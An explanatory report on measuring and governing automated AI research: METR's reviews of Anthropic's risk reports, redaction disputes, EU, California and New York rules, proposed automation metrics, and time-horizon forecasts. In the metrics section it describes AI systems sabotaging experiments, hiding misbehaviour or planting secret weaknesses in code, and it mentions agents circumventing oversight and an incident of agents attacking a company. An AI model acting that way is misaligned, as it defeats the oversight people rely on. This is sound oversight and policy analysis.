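Most of the criticism concerned the survey of 16 staff, especially its crucial question about replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% would have had to choose the same answer, so even a unanimous result was compatible with a substantial risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter their own percentage.

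The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer. The title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and the first line said that staff's answers would help rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated both this framing and the small number of respondents as minor problems, although the sample size is the easiest thing for an outsider to criticise.

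METR was more worried that people might not be able to answer such questions accurately, a problem that a larger survey would not solve. Its controlled trials of how AI tools affect programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their own work.

METR also found a mistake in the count. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had initially chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR, the accurate summary was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one of the five never directly answered the question.

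One missing answer hardly changes the result. The follow-up matters more, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If others had misread the question in a way that made the risk look lower, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR's most important objection was that AI could greatly speed up progress well before that point. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, research would be far from fully automated, but progress could still become much faster, with many of the same dangers.

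METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible account of it automating a whole field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

That kind of reassurance is available only for models the company has released. If Anthropic builds a model purely for its own researchers, no customers can notice what it can do, and outsiders must rely much more on the company's own argument.

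Anthropic responded to some of the criticism. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the count and one other detail. METR also recommended that the company look at earlier signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of its training methods and its spending on research. By the autumn, Anthropic was sharing such data with METR.

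### The review of the August report

Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It invited METR to examine that claim, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published two documents on 5 November.

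One assessment broadly covers how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. The other, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluates whether the August report was right about the models that existed on 15 July, the report's cut-off date.

METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Research could be moving twice as fast as before while the models doing much of the work were still too limited to cause a catastrophe. But a company that promises to act on an early warning has to recognise it even while the risk is low.

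METR also compared the public report with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reports. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97, which METR calculated from the private figures. METR thought readers would have learned more from being told that the speed-up was about 2 than that it was below 2.

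METR's criticism is fair. If the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, and errors in both directions are equally likely, there is about a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. The standard error is invented, but it is not unreasonable for something so hard to measure. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would lower that chance, but it still thought it plausible that the true value was above 2. A reader of the public sentence would probably have guessed that it was safely below.

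In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its best estimate, and a value above 2 wouldn't have been enough to show that the models had crossed the threshold, because the company's policy attaches other conditions to the doubling, including a plausible link to automated research. METR said only that it was plausible the models had crossed the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further and wrote, after reading their assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted by Mowshowitz). Her remark is weaker evidence about the August report than METR's own verdict, because it was a personal reading made in November, when Anthropic had newer models than in July. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis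 of where it stood.

### Who pays and who can redact

Donors fund METR, which doesn't accept payment for this work. AI companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell model use. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. This avoids the problem of an auditor depending on a client's fees, but METR still depends on the companies' cooperation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this dependence leads critics to question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic. An evaluator that publishes a harsh review might not get the same access next time.

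Companies also have some control over what METR publishes. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the May review. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, because it and METR were still trying out the process. METR said it wanted to move towards terms that allowed redactions but no general veto.

Anthropic still had a veto over the next review, in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as fairly lightweight and expected different terms in future. METR's description of the November terms mentions Anthropic's right to redact non-public information but not a veto.

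| METR's work on Anthropic | Non-public material | Anthropic's rights over the text | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026: automated research | Confidential supplement, survey questions, written answers | Redaction and veto | None |
| October 2026: misalignment | Internal version of the August report | Redaction and veto | None |
| November 2026: assessment of acceleration | Scores of unreleased models, training records, surveys, interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

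Anthropic used its rights most heavily when it formally had fewer of them, probably because METR had seen much more. A review based on a survey and a draft report contains few secrets, so publishing it in full does the company little harm. An evaluator that looks deeper will find more evidence that the company wants to keep private. The clean record of the earlier reviews was therefore a poor guide to what would happen once METR saw sensitive data.

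METR has some protection against Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, and that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

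These terms make it hard for a company to make an unfavorable verdict look favorable by cutting text, but they don't let a reader check whether the verdict is right.

### The dispute over the missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. After the redactions, METR complained that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. In his statement, which ETV Bharat printed, he called the decision a trade-off and said the company was still weighing it.

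His argument has some force. If METR is right that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a detailed account of how this happens would be valuable to any competitor. A safety organisation that published one could help other companies speed up too, which would work against its purpose.

But the commercial reason and the safety reason apply to the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which one a given redaction depends on. McCandlish isn't neutral either, because he is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. A year earlier, when METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it found the redactions in the public version justified on balance.

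McCandlish's argument also applies only to publication. A government office, or a second evaluator bound to secrecy, could read the full text and check METR's reasoning without giving competitors a roadmap. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the whole report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the redacted report is better than none.

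The public version of METR's findings includes benchmark evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, so readers can examine that claim and argue about the method. But they have little basis for judging METR's explanation of the speed-up or its view of what comes next. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Mowshowitz reports that it also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down.

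Mother Jones quotes two people who disagree about the danger but both find this unsatisfactory. A sceptic of runaway AI progress thought the report was "missing too much", and Cotra said the debate urgently needed better concrete evidence, and far more of it.

### Whether other developers have allowed the same

Other companies have given METR access, but to study different questions. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns agents that might operate without their developers' control, and doesn't assess how much AI speeds up each company's research. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

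OpenAI has worked with METR several times. Besides the tests of GPT-5, METR lists a review of OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight models, an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had some control over METR's text about GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the material cut from it included details of the assurance checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions, and that the company's review was reasonable for a document that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

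None of this is equivalent to the November work, which The Indian Express notes covers only Anthropic. In October, METR's list of its evaluations included no comparable study of the pace of research at OpenAI, Google or Meta. Those companies' claims about AI R&D therefore still rest mainly on their own tests and statements.

Outside evaluators may get more access. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, under an arrangement separate from the November assessment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he supports the idea too. Mother Jones compares these evaluators with bank examiners and finds that the AI arrangement falls far short of the same standards of independence. An AI company can still turn evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its examiners, and it decides what to show those it admits.

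As long as companies give outside evaluators access voluntarily, those that allow the closest inspection will also attract the most detailed criticism. Anthropic is the only company with an outside finding that it may have crossed its own AI R&D threshold. This doesn't show that it is closer to danger than OpenAI or Google, because nobody outside those two companies has published an equally close look at how fast their research is moving.

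## How policymakers use the results in rules and preparation

METR can study only what a company agrees to show it, but a government can order companies to report on their research and attach duties to what they report. Governments have done little of either for automated AI research. Officials use test results to keep up with what models can do, and a few laws make companies describe how they manage the risks. No score on a research test creates a duty by itself in the European, Californian or New York rules, although scores can matter indirectly.

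### What officials can learn

The UK government runs its own tests through the AI Security Institute, which it set up in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The institute has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and publishes results for policymakers, industry leaders and the public.

The AI Security Institute tests models' autonomy, or how much they can do without human help, and plots the scores by the models' release dates. One group of tests consists of simplified AI R&D tasks. Another simulates a model copying itself to other computers, and a third tests skills that a model would need before it could do anything that dangerous. A minister can use the chart to see whether models are improving at this kind of work. But the tasks are simplified, so the chart can't show how fast research is moving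 inside a company.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI to make it the government's main body for testing advanced models and measuring recursive self-improvement, according to a critique of the plan by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). CAISI would first need a method for measuring recursive self-improvement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI calls its own attempts to do so "still preliminary" and hopes they will help the field agree on shared standards.

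Some of the most useful facts exist only in company records. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of companies' research is automated, how much computing power companies give to experiments directed by AI, or how many improvements began as an AI system's idea. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, says that benchmarks and other existing evidence are insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI R&D, and describes companies' voluntary disclosures as patchy.

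Without such information, officials might not notice if AI progress accelerated. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in his Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that AI already improves too fast for most people to follow. If it started to improve much faster, people inside the companies would easily notice the difference, but others might not.

### What the European code requires

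The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic calculations). The amount of computation used in training therefore normally triggers these duties, regardless of the model's test scores.

A code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply by other means. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models by demanding information, getting access to the models or recalling them.

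The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among 14 capabilities that could lead to systemic risk. The code links automated research to loss of control, one of four risks that every company signing the code has to assess, rather than treating it as a separate risk. According to the code, people could lose control of a model because it autonomously creates or improves other AI systems.

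The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the company to define measurable tiers of capability for each of these four risks, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. The company must also say what safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will pass the highest tier reached so far. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes such as poor elicitation.

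A test score can therefore have consequences, but the company chooses most of them. Suppose a company's framework defines a tier as scoring at least 60% on its own set of research tasks, and a new model scores 65%. The company then needs the safeguards that the framework lists for that tier. A competitor could use different tasks and a different threshold. The Commission receives both frameworks without redactions, so it can at least see the difference.

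Low scores have the most direct effect. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older "safe reference model" if the new model scores no higher on up-to-date benchmarks, and if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The company can then skip the independent outside evaluation and the published summary of its report on the model. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it cleared Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.

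This gives companies a reason not to test a new model's abilities too thoroughly. The code tries to counter this by requiring good elicitation and a wide margin for measurement error. Neither requirement helps much once a benchmark is saturated, because a new model that is far better at research may then score no higher than the older one.

The code also requires a company to tell the EU's AI Office, before selling a model, how it has used that model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. No benchmark provides this information about automation. A company might never have to report on a model it keeps for its own researchers, because that model never goes on sale. The requirement could therefore miss models like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

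### California, New York and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models used inside a company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues quote its requirement that each large developer describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That could apply to an AI agent sabotaging its assigned research, but it doesn't oblige the company to report how much research its AI systems do.

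New York's RAISE Act is very similar, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Ball notes that both laws refer to loss of control over models used internally, which he reads as a vague reference to the dangers of automated research. Both let companies choose their safeguards, and neither provides a way to check in advance that companies do what they promised.

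These laws still changed the status of companies' promises. OpenAI had followed its safety policy voluntarily for more than two years before SB 53 legally required it to. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, a group called The Midas Project claimed within 24 hours that the company had broken the law and could owe millions in fines. Ball didn't say whether the claim was right, because he was advising an organisation writing about the law. He was more concerned that nobody had the standing to settle disputes about what the policy meant.

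A threshold in a company's policy can therefore have legal force even though no legislator wrote it. If the policy promises stronger safeguards above a certain level of research ability, a test result showing that a model has reached that level becomes evidence about whether the company is obeying the law. But the company can change what the law requires of it by rewriting the threshold.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two bills in Congress that would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Department of Commerce regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closest to setting a research threshold. It would require a report about an internal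 model that "when unprompted" has shown it can automate AI research or materially accelerate it.

The word "unprompted" could greatly affect which models the bill covers, because researchers normally tell an agent what to do. A literal reading might exempt a model that can do a month's research on request but cover a less capable one that starts a small project on its own.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it covers | How a test result matters |
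|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Optional route to complying with a law in force | Research automation as a possible source of systemic risk | Can put a model in a tier the company defined; low scores can help remove some duties |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Through thresholds in the company's own policy |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed; starts in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
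| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Confidential reports on internal use; fast incident reports | As evidence in a risk assessment |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in Congress | Internal models that can automate or speed up AI research | Demonstrated ability could trigger a report |

CSET judges that the first transparency laws do not focus on indicators of research automation, which is consistent with the Californian and New York rules. Officials may learn how a company thinks about the danger without learning how much of its research is now done by AI.

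### Measuring automation itself

In a study done at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to fill this gap. One is performance on research benchmarks. A rising score can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is. Nine of the others come from staff surveys, monitoring of daily work, or company records.

The easiest of these to calculate is the share of research spending that goes on computing:

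capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

If AI systems take over work that people used to do, spending should shift from salaries to computing. If a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on everything else, computing's share of spending is 75%. If computing costs rise to $9 billion and the rest stays the same, the share becomes 90%. Most companies already have these figures for their budgets and taxes. But one very large training run could produce the same rise with no automation. Chan and colleagues suggest also looking at what the computers are used for, since automation should show up as more computing for running AI agents rather than for training new models.

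They also want to know how researchers spend their days. Software could record researchers' screens and use AI to sort their work into activities, such as writing code, designing experiments, giving instructions to an AI assistant and reviewing its work. The company would report the average share of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code to directing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation, more direct than any benchmark score. The software wouldn't capture ideas that people have away from their desks, or measure how tiring it is to check code that someone else's agent wrote. Employees may also dislike having their screens monitored.

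The metric for oversight effectiveness measures how often AI-generated work turns out to be faulty. A company would take random samples of code changes, analyses of experiments and records of how training runs were monitored. For each sample, it would note who reviewed the work and how, what defects anyone found, when they were found and how serious they were. It would then report the defect rate for each level of review. If the defect rate rises while the level of review stays the same, the AI systems need closer supervision.

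Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work would be more misleading. If staff check the riskiest code most carefully, the checked code could contain more known defects than the rest even though the checks are useful. Defects in a scientific analysis are also harder to define than bugs in a program, and may take years to appear. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take more effort than any other they recommend for tracking oversight.

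Subversion incidents are cases in which an AI system tries to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding its misbehaviour or putting a secret weakness into code. For each attempt, including failed ones, the company would record what happened, how it found out, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions. A rising total is worrying, but it could also mean the company has become better at catching incidents. A total of zero could mean that the systems behave well or that they hide their misbehaviour.

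The companies would have to collect most of this themselves. Chan and colleagues ask governments to build confidential reporting systems, and suggest capital share and subversion incidents as good candidates to report this way. Outside organisations could write the time-tracking software and design staff surveys, which would help companies measure the same things in the same way. They could also estimate the number of researchers and the use of computing power from public sources.

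Even accurate figures could arrive too late, because most of the metrics show automation after it has happened. Chan and colleagues warn that the metrics could also miss the most important step. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, and all the other work had to wait for people to choose, automating that last task could make progress much faster but would hardly change the share of work that AI does.

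### Proposals for acting on the measurements

Fist and Khan, who work at the American think tank Institute for Progress, wrote their recommendations after AI company employees called on governments to "pace" AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues think there is empirical evidence of progress towards full automation of AI R&D, but they are less sure how much automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. In case pacing becomes necessary, they want government to specify in advance the thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Government would then give any company past a threshold incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

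Setting thresholds early makes it harder to design them around one company's interests, because nobody yet knows which company will reach them first. But officials could find such thresholds as hard to put into practice as Anthropic has found its own.

Fist and colleagues would like companies to voluntarily share figures on how far they have automated their research, but do not want the law to require companies to publish them. They think legal duties should focus on risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and documents that describe how a model is supposed to behave.

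OpenAI asks for more regulation on this point than the think tank does. The company says that it and its competitors "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law in which it already saw early signs of such progress. In a later post about its policy aims, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with shared measures of self-improvement.

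A company that already measures its use of AI in research would lose little from such a rule, while its competitors would have to reveal more. The proposal could still be sound, because one company's figures can't be compared with its competitors' unless they report theirs too.

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI's blueprint lists obligations that have to be carried out in sequence, but doesn't state their prerequisites. A duty to report recursive self-improvement, for example, requires someone to define the measure and test whether it works before reports from different companies can be compared. An agency also needs people who can interpret the reports.

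Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose policies that perform well across a range of plausible futures, instead of the best policy for one forecast. This is sensible when experts disagree so much about the speed of automation. Security is a good example, because research agents already have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. That would be a problem whether AI speeds up research by 20% or by a factor of five, so officials can ask companies to protect their agents without first deciding which forecast is right.

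*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) ties action more closely to automation by recommending four safeguards once AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate" development. Companies would have to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are built, detect agents that misuse computing power, protect information, and promptly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. Deciding what counts as significant is again the hard part.

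### Should a result trigger a binding duty?

The most serious objection to basing laws on AI research ability is the lack of good measures. A law needs a threshold that companies and courts can identify, and research tests don't provide a reliable one. If a legislator had written one of Anthropic's saturated tests into law, almost any new model would now trigger the rule.

Europe's computing threshold shows how quickly a number in law can go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned in a statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that hundreds of models could soon pass 10^25 operations and that the threshold might no longer single out the most advanced ones. They wanted the Commission to update the number and consider thresholds based on capabilities. Computing power is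 easy to count, but a research score depends on the control program as well as the model.

How much the poor quality of the measures matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the company must stop developing the model, it could lose months of work to a false alarm. If it only has to file a confidential report or allow an outside inspection, a false alarm does much less harm, and officials can set the threshold low enough to catch dangerous models early. Poor measures are therefore a stronger argument against automatic bans than against automatic reports or inspections.

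Critics also worry about what governments would do with the power. Ball opposes binding technical standards for now because he doubts officials could design good ones and thinks a bad attempt would probably make safety practices worse. AI may also soon change which safeguards are possible. Fist and colleagues are more willing to prepare rules, but want to avoid creating an agency that could easily be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

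Waiting also carries a political risk. Fist, Khan and colleagues fear that a public backlash against disruption from AI could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. A narrow rule written before such a backlash might prevent a much worse one, but only if it stays narrow, which its drafters can't guarantee.

Ball instead proposes private auditing, in which independent experts would check whether a company follows its own safety policy and report what they find, and a federal agency would supervise the auditors. He compares this with financial audits, whose fees he says average less than 0.1% of a listed company's revenue. Early drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE required audits but did not specify who would carry them out or how auditors would stay independent. Ball thinks legislators were probably right to remove those provisions at the time. He admits that auditors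 could become too close to the industry or treat audits as a formality. He has a personal interest in the idea, since he advises an AI verification institute and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

Binding triggers could also punish candid companies, because a company that searches hard for dangerous abilities is more likely to find them and set off the trigger. Chan and colleagues warn that firms might fear government intervention and understate how much research they have automated. Legally enforcing companies' safety policies could similarly penalize those that make precise promises, which are easier to break than vague ones.

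Common definitions would stop a company from escaping a duty by writing a weaker policy. Outside organisations could also collect the data, as Chan and colleagues suggest, using the same survey questions and methods everywhere. These measures would reduce the penalty for honesty but not remove it. A company would still decide how thoroughly to investigate its models, unless inspectors could run their own tests.

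The last common objection concerns commercial secrets. Competitors would learn a lot about a company's plans from figures on how it divides its computing power. Fist, Khan and colleagues think these concerns are manageable because leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the industry-wide technical facts. They accept that recent breakthroughs may be too sensitive to publish and that some information should go only to the government. The European system already works partly this way. Companies send the AI Office a full report on a model and publish a summary that can leave out sensitive commercial information.

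Governments could also publish only industry-wide totals or averages. That would protect individual companies, but it could hide the company that matters most. If three companies have capital shares of 60%, 60% and 90%, the average is 70%, the same as if all three were at 70%. Runaway progress might begin at one company, so a government needs the separate figures even if it publishes only the average.

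Governments also need staff who can interpret those figures. In 2025, the experts who led work on the European safety chapter said that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They wanted a technical foresight unit and a staff of 100 in the office's AI safety unit. Their model for hiring was Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind although it had no regulation to enforce.

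## How forecasters estimate when AI research will be automated

The foresight unit that those experts wanted for the AI Office would soon face the question of when AI systems will be able to do AI research without people. Several groups of forecasters already work on this question. AI systems have got better at programming and research tasks at a fairly steady rate for years, so forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when the systems could do researchers' work. The best-known trend is in the length of the tasks that models can complete.

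### The time horizon, step by step

The method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with the right skills on a set of software and reasoning tasks. A task that typically took them two hours counted as a two-hour task, however long an AI agent spent on it. METR then had agents attempt the same tasks and recorded how often each model succeeded. Task length predicted success well. The models of early 2025 almost always completed the shortest tasks and seldom the longest.

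METR then fits a curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of task length on one axis and the chance of success on the other. The curve is logistic, which means that it has an S shape, falling from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones. The formula is simplest when written in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (time horizon / task length)^k

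The exponent k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the time horizon, the odds of success are 1, so the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the 50% time horizon.

If a model's 50% time horizon is 16 hours and k is 1, each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. The model completes 80% of 4-hour tasks, 67% of 8-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview is close to this example. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours.

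METR first estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised figures of January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

### From two working days to a month

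A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, a forecaster can calculate when models would reach a month:

doublings needed = log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.38

at four months per doubling: 3.38 × 4 ≈ 13.5 months

at seven months per doubling: 3.38 × 7 ≈ 24 months

Models would reach month-long tasks around June 2027 on the fast trend and in spring 2028 on the slow one, counting from April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

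This calculation assumes that the starting point is accurate and that the trend will continue. The starting point is uncertain because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. As for the trend, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable part of the computing budget. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development would instead assume that each doubling takes less time than the last.

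Forecasters also have to decide whether a month is long enough and whether a 50% success rate is high enough. These choices can matter more than the data. The table shows the calculation repeated with stricter requirements, counting a work-year as 2,000 hours and starting from 4 hours wherever the required success rate is 80%.

| Required task length and success rate | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
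|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| One month, 80% | 5.4 | 21.5 months | 38 months |
| One year, 80% | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |
| Three years, 80% | 10.6 | 42 months | 74 months |

The dates in the table range from mid-2027 to 2032, though every row starts from the same model. The last two rows reflect a change of mind by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. In April 2026 he cut the 80% horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, this brings the date forward by about six months without any new measurement.

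The calculation also assumes that research resembles METR's software tasks, which have results that METR can check.

### How the AI 2027 team changed its methods

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. One of the forecasts behind it started from RE-Bench. The forecasters extended the trend in agents' scores to estimate when the benchmark would be saturated. They then listed the gaps between doing well on RE-Bench and doing a company's real programming work, such as longer projects and far more code. They estimated how long AI developers would need to close each gap and added these times to the saturation date.

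This is more careful than treating a saturated benchmark as automated research, but the benchmark supplies only the first part of the answer, and the estimates for the gaps are largely judgement. The model's typical result for a "superhuman coder" was December 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his own estimate later, to 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model, and now thinks that date looks more accurate. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have since added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened) were somewhat later.

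The AI 2027 scenario can be graded because it contains many dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to 75% in July as more data came in.

By August the AI Futures Project was combining three ways to predict when AI would reach "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One used the time horizon, in which the forecasters had come to see "huge weaknesses". They didn't know how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagreed about how much its growth would speed up.

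The second method, and their favourite, uses coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extend the trend in uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

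4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The target is less arbitrary than a time horizon of one year or three, but the starting value is harder to measure. A METR study found uplift values between 1.04 and 1.2, and Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. METR thinks the study's figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If uplift were 1.2, the same calculation would give 33 months instead of 21.

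The growth rate is based partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo used a lower growth rate than the surveys imply.

The third method uses the leading AI company's revenue. So far, that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extrapolate this relationship and guess how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder.

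All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his inputs. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

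### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

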